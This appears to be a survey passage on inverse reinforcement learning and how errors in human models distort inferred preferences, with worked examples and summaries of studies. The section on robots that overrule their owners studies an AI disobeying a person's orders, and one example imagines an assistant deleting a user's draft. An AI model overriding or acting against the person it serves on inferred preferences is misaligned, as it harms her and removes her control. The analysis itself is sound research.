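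A transport economist who wants to know how much drivers dislike tolls compared with delays would naturally want a bound on the error in a few named parameters. Hong and colleagues' theorem suits that purpose, provided that the list of parameters is right and the data determine their values. It doesn't cover using the estimate in an unspecified environment. Hong and colleagues accept that some environments magnify small errors in a reward function, and they chose to measure distance between parameters partly because performance can't be bounded without knowing the environment.

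Anyone building an assistant for people whose preferences are unknown needs the kind of guarantee that Skalse and Abate looked for, but their theorems show that such a guarantee requires knowledge of those preferences. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show how many people would be harmed, or how badly. Suppose an assistant assumes γ = 0.55 for customers whose γ is really 0.5, and advises each of them whether to walk on to the bakery. If its advice is judged at γ = 0.55, it misadvises everyone whose reward at the bakery is between 1.82 and 2, and none of them loses more than 0.1. If it assumes γ = 0.9 and its advice is judged at that value, it misadvises everyone whose reward is between 1.11 and 2, and some of them lose almost 0.8.

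## Proofs that assume less about the person

An analyst who distrusts his human model can assume less about the woman he is observing if he accepts weaker conclusions about what she wants. He might assume only that her mistakes lose her little reward, or that she makes fewer of them as she learns. Usually many reward functions will then fit her behaviour, so he needs a rule for acting without knowing which is hers.

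### Keeping every reward function that fits

Ng and Russell described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, then used a heuristic to pick one. Alberto Metelli and colleagues kept the whole set, now known as the *feasible reward set*, and asked how much data an analyst needs to estimate it. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), their 2021 paper was the first to study this question for an analyst who gathers data as he goes. In 2023 they proved a lower bound on the data any method needs, which holds even if the analyst can sample the outcome of any action in any state.

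Keeping the whole feasible set spares the analyst an arbitrary choice, but he still assumes she acts optimally. Suppose he believes she cares only about sunshine, and that the sunny side of the street is worth w more to her than the shady side, with w between −1 and 1. If she takes the sunny side both ways, every w from 0 to 1 fits. If she takes the sunny side out but comes back on the shady side because she was on the phone, only w = 0 fits, and the analyst concludes she doesn't care about sunshine at all. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) calls the feasible set unstable because changing one action in one state can shrink it from a continuum of reward functions to a single one.

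### A limit on each person's mistakes

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allow for such slips. Their analyst watches several people who share one reward function, and declares for each of them an upper limit ε on how much her mistakes cost her. He keeps a reward function R if it satisfies

(the best average reward anyone could get under R) − (the average reward she gets under R) ≤ ε

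for every person he watches. The averages count later steps for less, as usual. Rewards are never negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions, so that ε has a fixed scale. With ε = 0 for a single person, this is the original feasible set. With ε = 1 it excludes nothing.

For example, two sisters with the same tastes walk home by route A or route B. Let Δ be the reward for A minus the reward for B, which must lie between −1 and 1. The first sister takes A 90% of the time, and the analyst assumes that she loses at most 0.09 per walk on average. If A is better, she loses Δ on one walk in ten, so Δ is at most 0.9. If B is better, she loses on nine walks in ten, so B can be better by at most 0.1. The second sister is a poor judge of routes and takes A only 20% of the time, so the analyst assumes a looser limit of 0.4 on her average loss.

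| | Takes A | Declared limit | Values of Δ that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sister | 90% | 0.09 | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| Second sister | 20% | 0.4 | −1 to 0.5 |
| Both | | | −0.1 to 0.5 |

If the true Δ is 0.4, the second sister usually takes the worse route, but her behaviour still narrows the set. Adding a person never enlarges the set, and Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set exactly when that person's declared limit is below the largest loss they could have under any reward function still in it. A third sister who takes each route half the time could lose up to 0.25 here, so a limit of 0.3 would not shrink the set, while a limit of 0.2 would lower the upper end of the range for Δ to 0.4.

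A Boltzmann analyst who gives everyone the same β can do worse with the same people. If five more walkers behave like the second sister, all seven take A 30% of the time on average, and with β = 1 he infers that B is better by 0.85. The intersection stays at −0.1 to 0.5, because the new walkers only repeat an existing constraint. Kim and colleagues prove that enough poor demonstrators can make the maximum-entropy method go wrong in this way even if each person gets a β chosen to match her declared limit and one demonstrator is almost perfect.

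But the analyst still has to pick a reward function from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators, on average, most outperform a baseline policy, such as acting at random. For the two sisters, who together take A 55% of the time, this gives Δ = 0.5. For the seven walkers it gives −0.1, so the poor judges still outweigh the others, though by less. The rule requires a baseline that performs worse than the demonstrators, but these seven do worse on average than they would by choosing at random.

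### What the limits guarantee

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under a reward function in the set. For the sisters this is 0.1, because always taking A would lose that much if B were better by 0.1. One theorem bounds the error by the distance between optimal behaviour and the behaviour of a demonstrator, or a mixture of several demonstrators, plus the corresponding ε. The first sister alone gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29.

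A second theorem holds even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, the limit on some demonstrator's loss rules that function out. To do so, the limit must be close to what she would actually lose under some reward function that makes the right policy optimal. The analyst can therefore learn from poor demonstrators, but must know fairly precisely how poor they are.

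If a declared limit is false, the guarantees no longer hold. Suppose B is better by 0.4, but the first sister takes A out of habit. She loses 0.36 per walk, four times her limit. The analyst has excluded the true reward and may well send her down A. A constant reward (Δ = 0) fits any behaviour, so the set of possible rewards is never empty and he gets no warning. For example, if he declares that two people who always make opposite choices each lose at most 0.01, he will conclude that both are nearly indifferent.

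For the same reason, upper limits alone can never prove that A is better than B. Kim and colleagues show how to add comparisons between people. If the analyst also knows that the first sister does better than the second by at least 0.07 per walk, then 0.7 × Δ is at least 0.07, and the range of possible values for Δ narrows to between 0.1 and 0.5. Comparisons can also contradict the limits, and the analyst would then at least know that something was wrong.

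Kim and colleagues tested the method on artificial demonstrators in a gridworld of 400 squares with 20 portals, each usable only by those who knew about it. When every demonstrator knew a single portal, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 under the reward function recovered from one demonstrator and by 0.043 under the one recovered from 20. For maximum entropy, the shortfalls were 0.564 and 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002, compared with 0.594 to 0.330 for maximum entropy. These differences are large, but a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so a low score alone doesn't show that the method picks out the right policy.

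Their other experiment avoids that problem. They trained a small language model on the work of five artificial demonstrators, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools. They checked how often the model ranked a correct answer above one with at most a single error. A constant reward would score 0.5. Their method averaged 0.702, and maximum entropy averaged 0.323.

With real people, someone has to supply the limits, which Kim and colleagues list as a drawback. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance, but that requires an independent measure of how well the person is doing. The person's choices can't provide that measure, so the limits someone supplies are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

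### People who are still learning

Someone new to a film service tries comedies and documentaries before she finds out that she likes thrillers. Her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes, but the analyst may be able to assume that her choices will improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, defines such a person in two ways. Under both definitions, she sees her rewards and the analyst sees only her actions.

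A *no-regret learner* may choose in any way, as long as her total loss relative to always taking the best action grows more slowly than the number of choices, T. If the loss is at most √T, she loses up to 10 over 100 evenings and up to 100 over 10,000 evenings, so the upper limit on her average loss per evening falls from 0.1 to 0.01. When actions have later consequences, the comparison is with following the best policy from the start.

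A *Boltzmann learner* chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current reward estimates in place of the true rewards. Her estimates must approach the true rewards fast enough that their total error over time also grows more slowly than T.

| What the analyst wants to learn | From a no-regret learner | From a Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Her best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The Boltzmann policy for her true rewards | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
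| How strong each preference is | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

In the impossibility proof, a woman watches a thriller every night from the first evening. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 to her and comedies 0, or if both are worth ½. The analyst sees the same choices in either case, so he must give the same estimate. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so in one of the cases his estimate is wrong by at least 0.35, however many nights he observes. Some learners try comedies often enough to reveal more, but a learner can meet the definition without doing so.

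Finding her best action is easy by comparison. The analyst predicts that it is whatever she chose the day before. With rewards between 0 and 1, following these predictions gives a total loss at most 1 greater than her own. But this only copies her choices a day late, so it doesn't help an assistant meant to choose better than she does.

The paper extends this result to actions with later consequences, replacing the 1 with the number of states. This requires a further condition, because some mistakes can't be undone. If one choice at the start leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other leads to 0, with no way back, an analyst whose arbitrary first guess is wrong loses almost all the reward.

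The analyst can count how often a Boltzmann learner takes each action and convert the frequencies into rewards with the Boltzmann formula. Her early mistakes distort the counts, but later choices gradually outnumber them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the analyst's average error shrinks towards zero if her probability of taking each action stays above some fixed positive number. The bound applies only after she has tried every action, and it grows in inverse proportion to the probability of her rarest action, so it is of little use for a film she picks once a year.

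The result also means that if his estimate is wrong by at most e, the action with the highest estimated value is at most 2e worse than her best action. The conjectured bounds are tighter and don't depend on the rarest action.

Both definitions rule out people who never learn. The woman who orders cake every evening loses 0.1 each time, so she isn't a no-regret learner. An analyst who assumes she is one will wrongly conclude that she prefers cake.

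### Choosing when several reward functions fit

The walker who has only crossed sound bridges now reaches one that gives way once in a hundred crossings, and an assistant has to choose for her. Getting across is worth 10 to her and going round is worth 6. Falling in could be worth either −10 or −1,000, and the assistant considers −10 to be 95% likely.

| | Falling in costs 10 | Falling in costs 1,000 | Average |
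|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 9.8 | −0.1 | 9.3 |
| Go round | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An assistant that maximises the average reward sends her over the bridge. One that guards against the worst case sends her round, whether it measures the worst case by the lowest reward (−0.1 for crossing, 6 for going round) or by the largest regret (6.1 for crossing, 3.8 for going round).

The averaging rule depends on the 95%, which comes entirely from the prior because she has never had to risk a fall. An assistant using this rule would go round if it put the chance of the larger cost above 38%. The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, but it depends on which extreme reward functions the analyst left in the set. If he had dropped the cost of 1,000 as far-fetched, the assistant using this rule would cross as well.

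In 2007 Umar Syed and Robert Schapire used a different worst case, comparing the assistant's policy with the person's own. The assistant finds each policy's smallest advantage over hers under the reward functions it considers possible, and picks the policy for which that advantage is largest. Copying her always gives an advantage of zero, so the chosen policy is never worse than hers under any of those reward functions. If the walker would cross this bridge herself, the assistant crosses too, because going round would leave her 3.8 worse off if she doesn't much mind getting wet.

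### A robot that overrules its owner

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when a robot should overrule a person. In its model, the person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot either obeys or acts on the preferences it has inferred from her orders. Her orders follow the Boltzmann formula, and each decision is separate from the next.

If a robot's model is right and it maximises the person's average reward under its posterior, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It will always obey only if she never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain for her by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from her orders.

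The result changes if the robot's list of things she might care about is too short. Suppose she is choosing between a fast route and a slow one. Speed is worth 1 to her, but on 30 days in 100 the slow route runs past a lake, which is worth 2. She orders the right route every day. Lakes aren't on the robot's list, so it sees 70 orders for the fast route and 30 apparent mistakes. Under its model, the odds that she prefers speed, rather than having no preference, are about 3,700 to 1, and another hundred such orders would multiply them by 3,700 again. From then on it overrules her on every lake day, which leaves her worse off by 1 each time.

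In simulations with ten actions at each step, Milli and colleagues found that robots lacking relevant features obeyed too seldom, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

A wrong β did less harm. It changes only the scale of the maximum-likelihood estimate, so a robot that uses this estimate takes the same actions as it would with the correct β. A robot that uses the posterior average is more sensitive to the error. If its β is too high, it treats each order as stronger evidence than it is and departs from its prior too soon.

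They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation), and for each order it checks whether the preferences that best explain that single order would lead it to choose the ordered action. If the check fails too often, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulation, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

However, the test would miss the lake. If two routes differ only in speed, a taste for slowness can always explain why she asks for the slow one. The test works when there are more options. If the routes take 20, 30 and 40 minutes and she asks for the middle one, neither a taste for speed nor a taste for slowness can explain her choice, so the robot has reason to doubt its list.

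### When she knows that the robot is learning

So far, the person has acted as if unobserved, and the observer has only watched. An observer who can influence the situation may learn more. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers players such as a ranger who picks a patrol schedule and a poacher who responds to it.

Suppose the ranger patrols the north on half of all days. A poacher who values an unguarded visit at 10 and a guarded one at −4 expects 3 from going there, and so does one who values them at 6 and 0. Patrolling on 90% of days would deter the first, who would then expect −2.6, but not the second, who would expect 0.6. Bergerault and colleagues prove that a fixed schedule can leave the ranger with a loss that no amount of data removes. If she instead chooses schedules for what they reveal about the poacher, she can make the loss shrink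 in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, up to a logarithmic factor. Her method still assumes that the poacher chooses according to a Boltzmann formula and has a reward function built from known features.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) let the person help as well. They describe a game between a human, who knows the parameters θ of her reward function, and a robot, which has only a prior over them. Each sees what the other does, and both receive the human's reward. If she wants coffee, the robot is therefore rewarded when she gets it, not for getting coffee itself. The robot also has a reason to ask questions. At the doubtful bridge, an assistant that learned how much she minds falling in would raise her average reward from 9.3 to 9.6, so asking is worthwhile if the question itself lowers her reward by less than 0.3.

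She also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

1. Suppose θ = 0.49. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02.
2. A robot that expects her to act as if alone concludes that θ is below ½, with an average of ¼, and makes 90 staples. Her total is 92 × 0.51 = 46.9.
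3. If she makes one of each, she gets only 1 for her own work. But the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

She gains by making one of each when 92 × (1 − θ) and 92 × θ are both below 51, so when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert's natural behaviour therefore isn't always the best lesson, even for a robot that expects natural behaviour.

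Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated this in a gridworld with 500 random reward functions. When the simulated human acted as an expert, she went straight to the best spot and stayed there. When she taught, she gave up some reward to visit other good spots, and the robot, using maximum entropy, then made choices that scored higher on her true reward function. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate β. At β near 0 the robot learned nothing from her route, and at very high β too many reward functions predicted the same route.

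The simulated teacher was a program that knew exactly how the robot would interpret each step. The best pair of policies in the game also requires the two players to agree on a plan before the human learns θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow one. The robot still needs a human model to turn her actions into evidence about θ. Beyond the standard assumption that she pursues her own reward well, this model assumes that she knows how the robot learns and chooses her actions accordingly.

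Whether people do this is an empirical question, and a robot that guesses wrong can misread her choices. If it assumes she is teaching it and she walks straight to the lake, it may conclude that she doesn't care about the view on the other path, since a teacher would have shown it that too. If it assumes she is just out walking, it may conclude that she likes detours when she takes one to show it the view.

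## Experiments with simulated people

A programmer can simulate a walker who loves the lake but plans only three steps ahead. An analyst's algorithm then infers a reward function from her walks alone, using a human model that may or may not include her short-sightedness. The programmer checks whether the inferred reward function matches the one in the code.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people instead of recruiting them, because real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered, and an experimenter can't assign one bias to each participant. Asking participants for their reward functions doesn't help much, because an experimenter who is wrong about their biases will also misread their answers. In a simulation, the experimenter can measure the error in the inferred reward function exactly, but only for biases that someone has specified.

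### Biases as changes to one equation

A computer can find the best policy by starting with a guess at the value V of every state and improving it repeatedly:

new V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here P is the probability of each next state. This step is the *Bellman update*, and after enough repetitions the values converge. Chan and colleagues made biased planners by changing one part of the update at a time.

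| Part changed | Bias | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| "The largest" | Noisy choice | An average over actions, weighted by exp(β × value) |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each P to the power n, then rescale |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each P by exp(ω × the outcome's value), then rescale |
| Reward | Loss aversion | A gain r counts as log(1 + r), a loss of r as −c × log(1 + r) |
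| Adding up rewards | Caring about the best moment | Follow the highest single reward instead of the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or stop after h updates |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Divide (R + V) by (1 + kV) |

For example, a walker with n = 2 thinks a bridge will hold 84% of the time when it really holds 70% of the time. If getting across is worth 10 to her and going round is worth 8, she should go round, but she tries the bridge.

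The first experiment used 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. The simulated people took 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the analyst updated his beliefs by Bayes' rule. His score was the *log loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability he finally gave to the true reward function. A perfect score is 0, and the score rises without limit as that probability approaches 0. Giving all 64 candidates equal probability scores 4.16.

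### When a mistake is informative

Chan and colleagues found that an analyst with the right human model can learn more from a biased person than from one who plans perfectly. This was true for at least one strength of every bias they tested except loss aversion.

The café and the bakery show how this can happen. The café is worth 1 now, and the bakery, one step later, is worth either 2 or 3. With γ = 0.9, a perfect planner walks on in both cases, so the analyst can't infer the bakery's value from her choice. A short-sighted woman who plans with γ = 0.4 values the bakery at 0.8 or 1.2, so she stops at the café in the first case and walks on in the second. If the analyst knows that she plans with γ = 0.4, he can infer from a single choice whether the bakery is worth 2 or 3.

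How much a bias reveals depends on its strength. With γ = 0.3 she values the bakery at 0.6 or 0.9 and stops at the café either way, so he learns nothing. Chan and colleagues likewise found that many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. Their statistical comparison used the best setting for each bias, so it shows that some biased people reveal more than a perfect planner, but not whether a typical one does. One of the best settings was n = 0.1 in the illusion-of-control formula, but an n below 1 describes someone who thinks outcomes are *more* random than they are, which is the opposite of an illusion of control.

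They also proved that the advantage can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A perfect planner always takes the first, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person takes the second at a different rate for each θ, so her policy determines θ exactly. But the proof assumes that the analyst knows the whole policy. With β = 1, she takes the worse action 0.67% of the time if θ = 5 and 0.25% of the time if θ = 6. The analyst would typically need to see more than a thousand choices to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct value.

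The effect also appeared in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into a lane with slower traffic. The four candidate reward functions differed in how much the driver minded leaving her target speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, and the analyst's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 he would get by ignoring the data. With drivers who planned three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.690, about what he would get after narrowing four candidates to two. Among these drivers, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, which revealed their preference. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though this could be dangerous on a real motorway.

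### When the analyst ignores the bias

Chan and colleagues then repeated the inference with an analyst who assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This assumption harmed the inference far more than any difference between the biases did. In some cases the analyst would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior.

For example, suppose the bakery is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 3, and the woman plans with γ = 0.3. She stops at the café in both cases. An analyst who knows this learns nothing from her choice and stays at even odds, for a log loss of 0.69. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 and β = 10 thinks she would almost never pass up a bakery worth 3. After seeing one choice, he puts the odds at 24 million to 1 that the bakery is worth 0.5, and his average log loss over the two cases is 8.5.

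His advice also gets worse. With losses calculated at γ = 0.9, an assistant that relied on the even odds would send her on to the bakery, and she would lose 0.28 on average. If it relied on the inference instead, it would always send her to the café, and she would lose 0.85 on average.

An imperfect human model could still help. In many cases, an analyst who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also helped to model a person who looks a fixed number of steps ahead as one with a low γ, or the reverse. In the example, an analyst who assumes γ = 0.4, with the same β, gets an average log loss of 1.2, which is much better than 8.5 but still worse than the loss of an analyst who learns nothing.

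### Learning the planner from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An analyst who thinks her bias is hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

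Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead. They used a *value iteration network*, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. Every step is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any number would affect the output. It can then adjust the network to fit known rewards and behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

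Behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward function, so they needed further assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. They then tried two additions:

- The analyst knows the person's reward function on some maps. He trains the network on those and uses it to infer the rewards on the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The analyst first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

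They tested both on 14-by-14 gridworlds with 12 kinds of simulated people. Six had no noise: an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, one overconfident and one underconfident about where each move would lead, and two hyperbolic discounters, only one of whom foresaw her own temptations. The other six were the same people with Boltzmann noise added. The score was the true reward that an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their published results within each group gives:

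| How the analyst gets a planner | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learns it from maps with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Starts near optimal, learns both | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

The last column overstates the benefit of learning. For simulated people without noise, assuming optimality did as well as learning. For those with noise, learning from known rewards beat the Boltzmann assumption by about 8 points, nearly all of it from the two hyperbolic discounters. Learning without known rewards beat it by only 1 point. An analyst who knew only whether someone's behaviour was noisy would therefore have got most of the benefit by assuming optimality for people without noise and Boltzmann for the rest.

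The network also lost accuracy because it plans only approximately. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, about 10 percentage points more than the learned planners. The exact planner averaged 95% even for the five biased people without noise, although it did not model their biases. It failed badly on some of the noisy ones, recovering only 8.7% when the demonstrator was a plain Boltzmann planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

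Ignoring a bias may have done so little harm partly because the test was easy. Shah and colleagues suggest that if the person eventually reaches the best square on the map, the analyst learns where that square is, which is nearly enough to plan well. An assistant that had to trade one good thing against another would need to know more about the person's preferences.

One variant skipped the training on an optimal planner and learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch. Acting on the rewards it inferred earned 2.6% of the maximum reward. But when Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's next actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version whose planner started near optimal. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which implies that a method can predict behavior well while inferring the wrong rewards.

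Each run used 8,000 policies, each covering every square of a map, which is more data than anyone could collect from one person. Shah and colleagues also call the single planner a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Turning up the bias gradually

After proving their theorems, Hong and colleagues ran simulations to see how errors in the human model relate to errors in the inferred reward in practice. On three small maps, the goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping place was worth 1, and patches of lava ended the trip with no reward. Each move had a 30% chance of not going as intended. The analyst had to infer the goal's value, assuming that the person's choices were noisy but otherwise unbiased.

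The simulated people either underestimated the chance of going astray or used too low a discount factor. In both cases, the error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally as their behaviour moved away from the analyst's model. On one map, the error grew especially fast as the false belief got worse, but so did the difference in behaviour. That difference was therefore a better guide to the error than how wrong the person's beliefs were.

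Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling craft onto a pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how far a burst of power would move the craft sideways. To simulate pilots who were still learning, the researchers stopped the training of others early.

These results look milder than Chan and colleagues', perhaps partly because the two groups measured different things. Hong and colleagues' analyst estimated a single number between 1 and 4, so the squared error couldn't exceed 9. Chan and colleagues' analyst chose among 64 reward functions and was scored by log loss, which has no upper limit. Hong and colleagues also increased each bias gradually from zero.

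Hong and colleagues based one test on real players. Ten people played Lunar Lander, and many crashed before they had moved far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained a single policy to imitate them, then used this policy as the "true" human. The analyst's model followed the same policy with probability α and a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As α rose, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

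The simulated person trained by imitation had a bias that no programmer had written down, which is a real advance on the other simulations. But it averages ten people into one and lacks any habit that the network failed to copy. The experiment also improved the analyst's model by gradually mixing in the right answer, which researchers don't have in practice. When they correct one part of a human model, they can expose an error in another.

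### Options she never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person chose from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one she notices. The robot assumes that she also considered the plain packet beside it, which was cheaper and held more, so it concludes that she likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

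Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by whether the robot adds options that she didn't consider, misses some that she did, or both, and by whether she considered the best option. The routes in the table illustrate the five cases for a walker who wants to get home quickly. The last column gives the average *regret* from their simulations on 20-by-20 gridworlds, where reaching the goal was worth 2. They measured regret against a robot that knew her real options, so a negative number means the error happened to help.

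| The robot's error | She considers (minutes) | The robot assumes | She takes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a worse route | 20, 30, 40 | 20, 30 | 20 | 0.04 |
| Adds a worse route | 20, 30 | 20, 30, 40 | 20 | −0.04 |
| Misses one worse route, adds another | 20, 30 | 20, 40 | 20 | −0.001 |
| Adds a better route | 30, 40 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 0.228 |
| Adds a better route, misses a worse one | 30, 40 | 20, 30 | 30 | 2.059 |

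The first three errors are nearly harmless because she still takes the best route, and the robot correctly infers that she prefers speed. In the fourth case, she takes the middle of three routes, and the robot can't infer what she wants. In the last, she takes the slower of the two routes that the robot assumes she considered, so it infers that she likes long walks.

The average for that last error is uncertain because it comes from 24 simulated cases, one of which, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half the total. The median regret was zero for all five kinds of error, so the robot usually ended up with an equally good plan.

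Freedman and colleagues also proved that the average regret is exactly zero under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from the options she has as she would from the options the robot assumes, and the case with the two sets swapped must be equally likely. Each harmful mistake is then balanced by an equally likely mistake that helps by the same amount. The second condition probably fails for real robots. A robot with a street map will usually know more routes than its owner, so it will assume she has too many options more often than too few.

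They advise designers to assume too many options when in doubt. In the last row of the table, adding the 40-minute route to the robot's list would stop it from concluding that she likes long walks. The advice doesn't help with the peanuts, because the robot's list there is already too long. The shopper noticed only one packet, so she didn't turn down anything worse that could be added to the list.

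In a separate test, the simulated person had a bias that real people might have. She considered only paths that ended at the goal, because "goal" suggested an ending to her. One path avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the robot assumed she had rejected it. This small misunderstanding led to a regret of 0.666.

### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

The experiments described so far date from 2019 to 2022. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) used the same design on a larger scale, but its analyst knew the reward function and had to infer the bias. Each simulated driver ignored some of the objects on the road and had her own tendency to notice or overlook ice, traffic cones and parked cars.

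With 1,000 drivers on a simple grid and 125 drives from each, the analyst recovered the tendencies for ice and cones well, but did worse with parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried a penalty of 100, so the planner attended to parked cars whenever they mattered, whatever the driver's tendency. A bias towards ignoring them therefore seldom showed in the driver's behaviour. This suggests that the biases with the worst consequences may be the hardest to detect. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in scenes taken from recordings of real traffic, with about 12 minutes of driving from each.

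Banerjee and colleagues also applied a standard inverse reinforcement learning method to the behaviour of one driver who tended to ignore ice. They kept the true rewards fixed and fitted only noise, a discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice. The fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. So a wrong human model can be detected with rich enough data, though not with a single pair of options. But the experiment allowed only a few extra terms, and a more flexible reward function might have hidden the error.

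Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, planted biases in comparisons used to train language models. They took questions with known right answers, paired each right answer with one typical of some bias, and by default labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then had a second language model judge how likely each choice was to be biased, and lowered β for the choices it judged suspect.

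The arithmetic shows why this can work. With β = 1 throughout, three votes to one for the biased answer make its inferred reward 1.1 higher. If β is 0.1 for the biased votes and 0.9 for the other, the right answer's inferred reward is higher by about 1.7. Horter and colleagues report that models trained in this way chose the unbiased answer more often. But the method depends on the judge, and they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct it where its ratings were reversed. An answer key can supply such labels for questions of logic and statistics, but most questions about what people want have no answer key.

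### Biases that nobody wrote down

Some experiments simulate people who choose according to the same model that the inference assumes. The artificial participants in *From Weights to Words* (2026) choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the inference assumes that formula. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) simulates Boltzmann-rational demonstrators who ignore some features of the task, and fits their behaviour with the maximum-entropy method. Such tests can show whether the program works and how much data it needs, but not whether real people choose as the model assumes.

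Giving simulated people a different bias makes the test harder, but the result depends on which biases are included. Every planner that Chan and colleagues wrote is an altered Bellman update, which calculates the value of what might come next, so none of them represents a person who takes whatever is on the left without calculating anything. Averages also depend on the mix of simulated people, and nobody chose the proportions to match a real population. Shah and colleagues' figure of 67.0% for the optimality assumption would have been about 87% if none of their simulated people had been noisy.

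Researchers can use language models to simulate people whose quirks no programmer chose. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) gives a model a written description of someone's tastes and has it answer questions as that person would. The paper notes that the realism of its results depends on how faithfully the model imitates human answers. The evidence that models can do this is mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), the best model predicted people's choices in a survey about home heating with an average accuracy of 77%, which the paper describes as insufficient for practical use. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons in which language models were less patient than people and more consistent in gambling and budgeting tasks. A simulated population with those traits would make inference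 look easier than it is, at least where human inconsistency is the main obstacle.

A written description also isn't a reward function, so the programmer no longer has an exact answer to compare with the estimate. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various things. Someone who would pay 12 for a mug and 20 for a lamp should pay 8 to swap the mug for the lamp. The models' answers broke rules like this, and no single utility function reproduced the answers faithfully. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* offers a partial substitute for the missing answer. It estimates a model's preferences separately from ten standard economic choice tests and from games, using the same units so that researchers can compare the two estimates. Agreement would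 be encouraging, but both estimates rely on assumptions about how the model makes decisions.

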